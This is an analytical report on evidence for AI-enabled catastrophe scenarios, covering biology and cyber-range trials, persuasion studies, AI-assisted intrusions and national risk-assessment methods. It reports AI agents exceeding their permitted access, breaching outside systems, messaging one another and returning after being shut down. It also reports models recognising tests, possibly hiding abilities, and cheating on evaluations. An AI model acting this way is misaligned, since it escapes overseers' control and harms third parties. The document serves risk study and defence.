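Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6 percent). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference came closest to significance in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group succeeded. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

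Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped with the core sequence. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the lower rates they saw, their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. The counts of four and five favour no effect over doubled odds by only about 2.4 to 1.

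Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A tenfold increase therefore looks very unlikely for these models. A doubling is well within the interval and would double the expected loss in a risk model like SaferAI's. The estimate is for a single task, but an attacker would have to complete all of them.

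The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. In other ways, the trial may understate what AI can do. Participants had four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. A determined group could practise for longer than eight weeks and use newer models.

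Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly for their high scores on tests of biological knowledge, including one on virology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert's estimate of epidemic risk rose fivefold if AI reached capabilities such as matching top virologists on a test of this kind. But the trial suggests that a model can do well on such tests and still make little measurable difference to a novice, perhaps because novices can't tell when it is wrong. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Trained biologists might gain more from the same models, but the trial did not include any.

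### A simulated attack on a company network

In the payment outage scenario, AI gives five attackers skilled help they otherwise lack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests part of this assumption with a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

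In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. By July, the most capable American models were reaching step 28.5 on average, according to CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart.

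With only ten attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 successes could be luck. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. But the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts, and this makes real progress more likely.

The range leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so failure has little consequence. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, an attacker who can make five independent attempts has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 30 percent chance against a company that notices the first failure and shuts the attacker out.

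The model also starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether the five attackers could get into the payment processor's systems in the first place. The range doesn't measure uplift directly either, because AISI did not compare groups of people working with and without the model.

Completing the range shows that a model can replace many hours of expert work, which bears on how few people an attack needs. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the 20 hours are an estimate for a human and AISI's reports give no clock time for the models. Even a clock time would cover only the preparation for the outage. The range also ends too early to test recovery. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attacker's final objective as stealing data from a protected database, after which nobody has to repair the network.

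### Who can use the capability

In CAISI and AISI's July test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished it in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later released the model's weights, so outsiders can run it on their own computers, where Moonshot can't watch for attacks or close accounts.

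The first reported completion by an open-weight model came only about three months after the first by any model, but this is a single success in one case. In a broader comparison, AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. It cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

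Test scores also overstate what ordinary customers can do with a closed model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas the public versions have them on.

### Adding defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker reached every target without defenders and none against the best defence. On a complex enterprise network, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45 percent and slowed the attack threefold.

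On the enterprise network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did, but the attacker still captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The smaller model had failed to change stolen passwords and had locked itself out.

These results come from a handful of scenarios, and the researchers include employees of two companies that sell security products and training. The tests on the networks of 6 and 30 machines lasted only an hour. An attacker who gets nothing in an hour might succeed within a week, and the attackers in the payment scenario could spend months preparing.

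A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen had a less reassuring result. Of the models tested, only Claude Mythos got through a defended network to full administrative control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The two tests are compatible, since "defended" can mean anything from a few monitoring tools to an opponent who responds to every move.

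### Persuading strangers

Disinformation scenarios assume that AI can change people's minds more effectively than human campaigners, or with fewer workers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and two other universities compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

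In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation lasting about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

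The debaters matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information it can produce in a short time. This matters for concentration because a small group could use AI to replace a large team of writers.

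AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in a separate experiment, in which participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, which was not part of their registered plan. Among those who gave their views on the policy positions again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a typical gap of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

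These results are far from showing that AI persuasion could cause a catastrophe. If a campaign got 5 percent of a country's voters to have one such conversation (an illustrative figure), the average shift across the electorate would be 0.05 × 12.9 = 0.65 points at first and about 0.1 points ten months later. A point on an attitude scale isn't a percentage point of the vote, and rival campaigns may use AI too. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid surveys, while most voters would have to be persuaded to start a conversation.

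Some consequences are irreversible even though the effect fades. Voters who change their minds back a month after an election can't take back their votes, and the donations had already gone to charity. Repeated conversations might also sustain or increase the effect, but the study did not test this. Hackenburg and colleagues discuss whether persuasive AI would strengthen already powerful groups or help small ones compete with them, but their experiments don't answer this.

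### What passing and failing can show

Failing a test that is easier than the real task can be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the model could do the real task.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model could take over a well-defended network. A model with that ability would finish an undefended range 95 percent of the time, and a model without it would finish 60 percent of the time. (These figures are illustrative.) The analyst's estimate should rise to 28 percent if the model finishes the range and fall to 3 percent if it fails.

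This reasoning assumes good elicitation, meaning that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If poor elicitation cut the two success rates to 50 and 30 percent, a failure would lower the estimate only to 15 percent.

A failed test rules out an ability only for a particular version of a model under particular conditions. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. A month later, AISI reported that the newer version had completed the attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes how some people mistakenly judged Mythos Preview by tests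 of an early, weaker version.

One such condition is how much text a model can process. AISI normally limits it to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) on its shorter cyber tasks to compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in every attempt, and it did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. On the ranges, models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Results also depend on supporting software. Booz Allen deliberately tested models without any, and its ranking of them disappeared once it added a cheap program.

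Models can also behave differently if they recognise a test. AISI's list of publications describes an AI agent that worked out AISI's name from inside its isolated test environment and inferred who one of its operators was. Such a model might hide an ability, so failing the test would be weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

Cheating makes a passing result less informative. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and agents tested by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues looked up published solutions. A model that finds the answer online has shown that it can search, but there is probably no published solution for exploiting a payment processor's weaknesses.

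A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer show how much better a new model is. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93 percent on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks behind SaferAI's risk models. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-form tasks every time. Harder tests can make the differences between models visible again. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on a newer set that uses real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those challenges measure progress better, but solving more of them still doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do.

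The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* acknowledges that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. Test ranges with defences and longer trials would improve that understanding, but they could not test whether anyone wants to carry out an attack.

### Speed, reversibility and concentration

The experiments cover the three properties unevenly.

| Property | Tested so far | Still untested by these experiments |
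|---|---|---|
| Speed of preparation | Novices with AI grew cells about six days sooner; AI defenders slowed one network attack threefold | How long a complete attack on a real organisation takes |
| Speed of harm and response | How quickly AI defenders detect intruders in a few simulated networks | Time from the triggering event to the catastrophe threshold; how quickly a real organisation can stop the harm |
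| Reversibility | How much attitudes drift back within months | Restoring payments, recovering losses or rebuilding trust |
| Concentration of attackers | Models complete a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours; novices show no clear gain on the core laboratory sequence | How many people a complete attack needs with and without AI |
| Concentration of access | An open-weight model finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts | How many people with access would try to misuse it, and could |
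| Concentration of events and victims | Nothing | Whether harm comes in one event or many, and who suffers it |

Some of these gaps will remain because researchers can't release a dangerous pathogen to see how fast it spreads. But engineers can safely practise recovering from a cyberattack by using a copy of a network. None of the titles in AISI's list, which runs to late October 2026, mentions a recovery exercise. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges, which will help measure detection and resistance, but to measure recovery, the exercise must continue after the attack has succeeded.

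A recovery exercise for the payment outage could start with payments already stopped on a copy of the processor's network. Engineers would try to restore service while attackers, using AI in some runs but not in others, tried to keep it down. This would show whether AI makes the repair harder, which the simple restoration drill imagined earlier would not. The exercise should measure how often restoration takes more than nine days after detection, because the $1 billion loss depends on a delay that long.

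One successful exercise would not be enough to show that the engineers can reliably meet the deadline. Even if they met it in ten out of ten independent exercises, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

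## Evidence from incidents and historical cases

Past incidents are the best source for five numbers that scenario writers otherwise have to guess: the time to detect an attack, the time to stop it, the recovery time, the number of attackers and the spread of the harm. Recovery exercises are less realistic because the engineers know from the start that they are under attack, which they would have to work out first in a real one. Few incidents provide all five numbers, and two of the best-documented incidents from 2026 weren't misuse.

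### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful.

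Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of which data to take. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic calls this the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. Outside security researchers quoted by Ars Technica that November doubted it, and Anthropic published no technical traces that other companies could use to check the account. Anthropic's own evidence also counts against a strong reading of the claim, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic describes these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous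 attacks.

Part of the dispute comes from treating a share of the work as a share of the decisions. If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same number of people could run five to ten times as many operations, assuming nothing else limited them. That would be a large uplift even if every attack needed an operator's approval to continue. The approvals matter more for the law, because they might keep a campaign like this outside the scope of California's SB 53.

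The case is much less helpful on timing. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation and ban the accounts it found, but it gives no start date, so the time to detection is unknown. The bans may not have ended the intrusions, because the group seems to have handed its access to other teams. Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part or how long the victims took to recover, and recovery can't restore the secrecy of stolen information.

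Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that the security company Sysdig observed an intrusion on May 10, 2026 in which an AI agent took over once the attacker was inside and stole data from a database in under an hour. One intrusion can't establish a typical speed, but most organisations need much longer than an hour to respond.

Anthropic's next large collection of cases came out in September 2026. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 GTG labels for that collection in its entry for the 2025 espionage report. The count covers what Anthropic noticed on its own service and would rise if the company got better at looking, so it doesn't measure how fast misuse is growing.

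### Two intrusions that nobody intended

OpenAI models running without their usual safeguards breached an Australian Medicare website in June 2026 and Hugging Face in July while trying to complete tasks in training or testing. The two cases can help measure detection and response. But because no person intended either breach, they aren't evidence of what human attackers want or how hard a determined group would fight to keep its access.

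The Hugging Face attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which puts detection around July 11. The company disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about odd activity in its own systems on July 19 and connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20.

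So the victim took about a day to notice, and the developer took eight or nine. But OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They shut it down, and cyber tests resumed two days later. The agents were back on the internet by July 8.

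OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The company took 23 days after the June alert to understand what was happening. The 30-minute alerts it promised after the breach would shorten the response only if the recipients recognise the problem and have the authority to stop a test.

Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the attack. OpenAI began containment on July 20 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with that family of models. But it then found another version, which it shut down on July 29.

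Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's defenders also used AI, which helped them spot the intrusion and then analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Their first attempt failed because commercial models, whose safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, refused to process the attack data. The team then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. A scenario in which safeguards slow attackers should account for the fact that they may also slow defenders.

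The agents gained extensive access but did limited harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. If people had directed the attack, they might have used the same access to do lasting damage, or moved more quietly and stayed longer.

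### Eighty-four days

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government statistics portal on June 18 (June 19 in Australia). OpenAI reported the incident to the government on September 10, 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents tabled in Australia's parliament, so the delay can be divided into stages.

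OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after about 55 days. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later. The email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the agency confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia's systems apparently never detected the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

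In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the case, but a 29-day delay is not unusual. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia had taken 50 days or more to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 data breaches. The comparison is rough, because telling a regulator is different from warning a victim who may still be exposed, but it suggests that slow notification is a common problem that AI did not introduce.

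First accounts of an incident can also be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In a later statement, relayed by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Hugging Face corrected its published figure for the length of the attack and its description of the affected datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Anyone taking numbers from an incident should record the date of the account they used.

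The payment outage scenario should keep its one-day allowance for detection rather than adopt the 55 days from the Medicare case, because every shop in the country notices when card payments stop. Reading files on a statistics portal causes no disruption, so the Medicare case is a better guide to slow, hidden harms, such as the gang's three-year diversion of payments.

### Attacks without AI

The 2022 attack on the Australian health insurer Medibank provides an older baseline. Criminals took data on about 9.7 million current and former customers. OAIC's *Medibank data breach*, a timeline of what Australia's privacy regulator alleges, dates the data extraction from about August 25 to October 13. Security software raised alerts, but staff did not follow them up properly until October 11, 47 days in. The theft ended about two days later, as it did at Hugging Face. Two cases are far too few to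 establish a rule, but any long delay in them came before anybody understood the alerts.

The criminals later published Medibank data online, which nobody can undo. A 2024 breach at the prescription service MediSecure exposed the data of about 12.9 million people, nearly half of Australia's population. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident*, the government coordinated the response for 138 days, and the company entered administration within three weeks of the authorities hearing about the attack. The harm came from one attack on one company but was spread over millions of victims.

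The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how fast harm can spread between organisations that use the same software. The ransomware, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries from May 12, according to Britain's National Audit Office. A security researcher stopped most of the spread that same day by activating an off switch in the code, without at first knowing what it did. A scenario that assumes a similar rescue would be relying on luck. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which took roughly a week to get back to normal. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so whether an organisation was hit depended largely on whether it had installed the fix.

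NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread around the world within hours. A White House assessment, which a former official confirmed to Wired, put the damage at more than $10 billion. This single incident, which involved no AI, did ten times the damage required by California's $1 billion threshold, so the baseline risk of a cyberattack on that scale isn't zero. But the damage was only a tenth of the $100 billion that counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study, and about a twentieth of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

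The shipping company Maersk was one of NotPetya's largest victims. Its chairman said in 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The payment outage scenario requires engineers to take more than nine days after detection, which Maersk's experience makes believable. Maersk's experience gives less support to the scenario's losses, because the company kept about 80 percent of its usual volume moving by hand and lost at most about $300 million, or $30 million for each of the ten days. Employees can record containers on paper more easily than a country can process card payments that way, but the case is still a reason not to assume that nobody will improvise.

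The 2017 attacks still show how quickly an attack can spread through shared software and how unevenly victims recover. Defenders may not get the two months' notice they had before WannaCry, because attackers could use AI to find flaws and strike before software makers have a patch ready. But if defenders use AI first, there may be fewer flaws left to exploit.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the most useful case for studying intent. Its leaders wanted to kill on a huge scale, and they had thousands of followers, some with scientific training, and assets often estimated at around $1 billion. Their attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths, but their nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, killed 13 people and sent more than 5,000 to hospitals. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, traced much of the biological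 failure to a lack of hands-on skill, which the cult had not gained from its money or textbooks.

AI would have to fill this gap in many biological scenarios, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear sign that the models of mid-2025 did so. Aum also shows that a group with resources can want to carry out such an attack. The cult had used nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto nine months before the subway attack, killing at least seven people, and the police still had not arrested its leaders. The subway attack itself was over too quickly for anyone to stop, so the real chance to prevent it was during those nine months.

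| Incident | Time to detect | Time to stop | Recovery | Attackers | Spread of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Unknown | Ten days to map and ban accounts | Unknown | One state-backed group of unknown size | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | About a day (victim); 8 days (OpenAI) | Two days | Main repairs done by July 16 | None: no human intent | Mostly one company |
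| Medicare portal, 2026 | Up to 55 days (OpenAI) | No sign of continuing access | Repairs under way by September 14 | None: no human intent | One portal; lesser activity at three other bodies |
| Medibank, 2022 | 47 days | About two days | Impossible for published data | Unknown | 9.7 million people |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hours | Same day, partly by luck | About a week in English hospitals | One state-backed group | At least 100 countries |
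| NotPetya, 2017 | Hours | Too late for most victims | Ten days for Maersk's computers | One military unit | Worldwide; over $10 billion |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Minutes | Too late for most victims | Impossible for the dead | Ten people on the day, thousands in the cult | One city; 13 dead |

The attacker column has the weakest evidence. Investigators can usually identify the organisation behind an attack but not how many of its people worked on it, and supporting a claim about AI uplift requires knowing how that number changed.

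### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, issued a formal warning about frontier AI and cyberattacks on June 25, 2026. It considers these models a source of systemic risk, but this official judgement is broader than the observations in the warning.

The Board says the models can already find unknown flaws and carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems. It adds that they can build a working attack tool in minutes or hours, where experts needed days or weeks, and that malicious actors already use AI to improve their attacks.

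The Board's remaining claims are inferences, and it mostly words them that way. It says attackers will "likely" obtain models as capable as those defenders now use under controlled conditions, and that attackers are "likely" to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term. Attacks "could" then spread through shared suppliers and software until people lose confidence in the financial system. The warning cites no incident or financial loss to support these inferences.

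Its most specific warning is about the time available to fix software flaws. Software makers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. If AI finds many serious flaws at once, banks may have to choose between leaving them open and installing fixes without proper testing, which could itself cause outages. Having too little time to fix flaws makes attacks more likely to succeed, but the warning doesn't cover how long engineers would have to stop the harm once an attack began. An outage caused by a badly tested fix would be an accident, even if fear of misuse had led to it.

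The Hugging Face attack came two weeks after the Board adopted the warning. It supports part of the warning, since AI agents carried out a multi-stage attack on a real company. It provides little evidence about the warning's later steps, because Hugging Face isn't a bank and the attack didn't spread through the economy.

Ros (2020) is more cautious about those later steps in *The making of a cyber crash*, an older paper published by the Board. Ros concludes that some cyber incidents have come close to threatening the whole financial system, but that a systemic one would need several amplifying factors to occur together while the defences against them failed. The evidence also suggested that an incident would become systemic only if it spread beyond broken computer systems, through financial losses or a loss of confidence. For the payment outage, a rush to withdraw savings on day three would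 be a more worrying sign than a slow repair.

### Drawing conclusions from rare events

Ros estimates the likelihood of accidents from how often they have happened, but judges deliberate attacks by the attackers' capability, intent and opportunity. This distinction is sensible because attackers, unlike lightning, can respond to what they learn. For the same reason, the probability of misuse can't simply be calculated from the historical record.

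The record is also short. If something has not happened in n years, the highest yearly probability that still leaves a 5 percent chance of such a quiet period is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a certain kind of catastrophe hasn't happened in thirty years, the upper limit on its annual probability is 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With only three years of data, the limit is 63 percent. If the AI that makes the attack possible has existed for only one year, the limit is 95 percent, so the absence of a catastrophe rules out almost nothing. Data from before the AI existed still help to estimate the baseline risk, but they can't show how much the new capability adds to it.

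A few very costly attacks can dominate the average loss, as in the risk models, and incomplete records may miss them altogether. An analyst whose records happen to include only half of all attacks has about an even chance of missing the costliest one. (Like the other numbers in the rest of this section, this one is illustrative.)

Estimating events larger than any on record is harder still. Analysts often assume that the frequency of losses above some size x falls in proportion to x^−α, where a smaller α means that huge losses are more common. Suppose one cyberattack every five years costs more than $1 billion. The expected gap between attacks that cost more than $100 billion then depends almost entirely on α:

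| α | How much rarer a $100 billion attack is | Average gap between such attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 50 years |
| 1 | 100 times | 500 years |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 5,000 years |

These values would be hard to tell apart with a few decades of data, yet their implications differ a hundredfold. When α is 1 or less, the formula gives no finite average loss. Real losses can't exceed everything there is to lose, which makes the average finite, but its size then depends mostly on where the analyst sets that limit.

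Missing cases can make attacks seem more or less successful than they are. If 100 groups attempt an attack, two succeed, and only those two and ten of the failures become public, the success rate appears to be 17 percent instead of 2 percent. Espionage has the opposite bias, because successful spying goes unreported. The number of known incidents also depends on who is looking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search through billions of past runs, so part of the apparent surge in AI incidents in 2026 comes from that search.

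Incidents are more informative about the early steps of a scenario, which happen often enough to count. If the "handful" of organisations that GTG-1002 broke into was five of its 30 targets, its success rate was 17 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 35 percent. With 50 breaches among 300 comparable targets, the interval would narrow to roughly 13 to 21 percent. To provide that data, companies would have to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, and they currently have little reason to.

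## Comparing scenarios with one another

A government that can afford only one new programme must choose whether to prepare for a payment outage, a pathogen attack or a seizure of power. Jackson and colleagues find that writers have become much better at developing catastrophic scenarios but have few systematic ways to compare how much each one matters. Civil servants have compared floods with terrorist attacks in national risk assessments for years, so those assessments are a natural place to look for a method.

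### What has to match before a comparison

Two scenarios can swap places in a ranking because their writers made different choices, even if everyone agrees on the facts. The time horizon is easy to overlook. A 2 percent chance over five years sounds worse than a 1 percent chance over two, but it comes to about 0.4 percent a year, compared with 0.5 percent. (As before, figures for invented examples are illustrative.)

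Scenarios being compared also need the same catastrophe threshold. Stix and colleagues report that the American government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment counted a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event if direct economic losses exceeded $100 million, while a cyberattack on data had to cost at least $1 billion. A $500 million attack would therefore have counted if it hit physical infrastructure but not if it hit data. There may have been good reasons for the difference, but counting the events above each threshold wouldn't show which kind of attack more often causes losses of a given size.

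When scenarios have different baseline probabilities, the most likely one may not be the one whose probability AI has increased by the largest proportion. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a long payment outage from 4 to 5 percent and the chance of a pathogen attack from 0.05 to 0.3 percent. The outage is still far more likely, and AI adds more percentage points to its probability (1 against 0.25). But AI multiplies the chance of the pathogen attack by six and the chance of the outage by only 1.25.

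Both scenarios should also assume the same safeguards. An estimate of epidemic risk that assumes companies screen orders for genetic material shouldn't be compared with a cyber test of a model whose safeguards are switched off. The scenarios should also be equally pessimistic. A comparison between the seven-day outage and the worst pathogen anyone can imagine would partly reflect how pessimistic each writer was.

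### How the British government compares risks

The British government tries to make its scenarios equally pessimistic by asking for the same kind every time. Its National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) covers the most serious risks facing the country. The public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July 2026 and contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

Each risk in the UK government's National Risk Register has a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). According to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this standard is used because officials could otherwise compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

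Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and plot the two scores on a grid. The likelihood score starts at 1 and rises by one point at 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 percent. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

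The horizon is two years for malicious risks, because attackers can change their plans quickly, and five years for all other risks. This difference affects the scores. An event with a 2 percent chance of happening each year has about a 4 percent chance over two years and a 9.6 percent chance over five. A payment outage with that yearly chance would therefore score 3 if attackers caused it and 4 if a botched update did. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a similar method with a five-year horizon, so readers should check the horizons before comparing scores across the two documents.

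The broad bands can also hide uplift. If AI tripled the two-year chance of an attack from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, the score would stay at 3, but a rise from 0.9 to 1.1 percent would move it from 2 to 3.

The word "reasonable" also leaves some freedom in which scenario to choose. Suppose a 21-day outage has a 3 percent chance over two years and a 60-day outage 0.5 percent. Both are plausible, but choosing the longer one lowers the likelihood score from 3 to 2 and roughly triples the losses. Expert panels review the official scenarios, which should make them more consistent, but a single point on the grid still can't represent both outages.

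Speed and reversibility don't have scores of their own, but the UK government estimates how long some effects would last, which the grid doesn't show. For a cyberattack on policing infrastructure, it expects the most severe effects to last several days and says disruption could last months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

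Mengesha and colleagues, citing works from 2018 and 2021, report that the NSRA excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year. The 2026 guide uses a five-year horizon for non-malicious risks, so the rules may have changed since then. A cut-off based on likelihood alone works poorly for the very worst outcomes, because an event just below 1 in 100,000 that would kill all 8 billion people has an expected toll of almost 80,000 deaths a year. But some forecasts put the likelihood of extreme AI risks well above that cut-off, so the short horizon is probably the bigger obstacle to including them.

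### AI as a chronic risk

The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It uses this likelihood and impact grid for acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks without scoring them, on the grounds that such methods work less well for systemic and enduring problems.

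Mengesha and colleagues argue that the British approach by definition excludes the hard-to-anticipate scenarios that AI will introduce. This seems a little too strong, because officials responsible for an acute risk have to show how chronic risks, including AI, could make it worse. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* links AI to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, so an AI-assisted attack on a bank can affect the score for cyberattacks. A leader who uses AI to seize power is harder to classify. The 2026 edition has a new entry on interference in democracy, but a coup from within is a different problem, though the government does keep some sensitive risks out of the public version.

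Assessing AI as part of existing risks makes sense because a shop that can't take cards needs the same help whatever caused the outage. But readers then can't tell from the score how much AI contributes to the risk.

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2024, gives AI its own heading alongside asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Separate headings make AI more visible but create overlaps. A pathogen attack planned with AI could fall under both AI and pandemics, in which case adding up the two risks would count it twice.

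### Why one total score misleads

Some analysts prefer a single number to a grid. Suppose a team scores three scenarios from 1 to 3 on speed, irreversibility and how few attackers they need, where 3 is the most worrying score for each property. The team then adds up the scores, first with equal weights and then with one property given triple weight.

| Scenario (all scores illustrative) | Speed | Irreversibility | Few attackers needed | Total, equal weights | Total, speed tripled | Total, irreversibility tripled |
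|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
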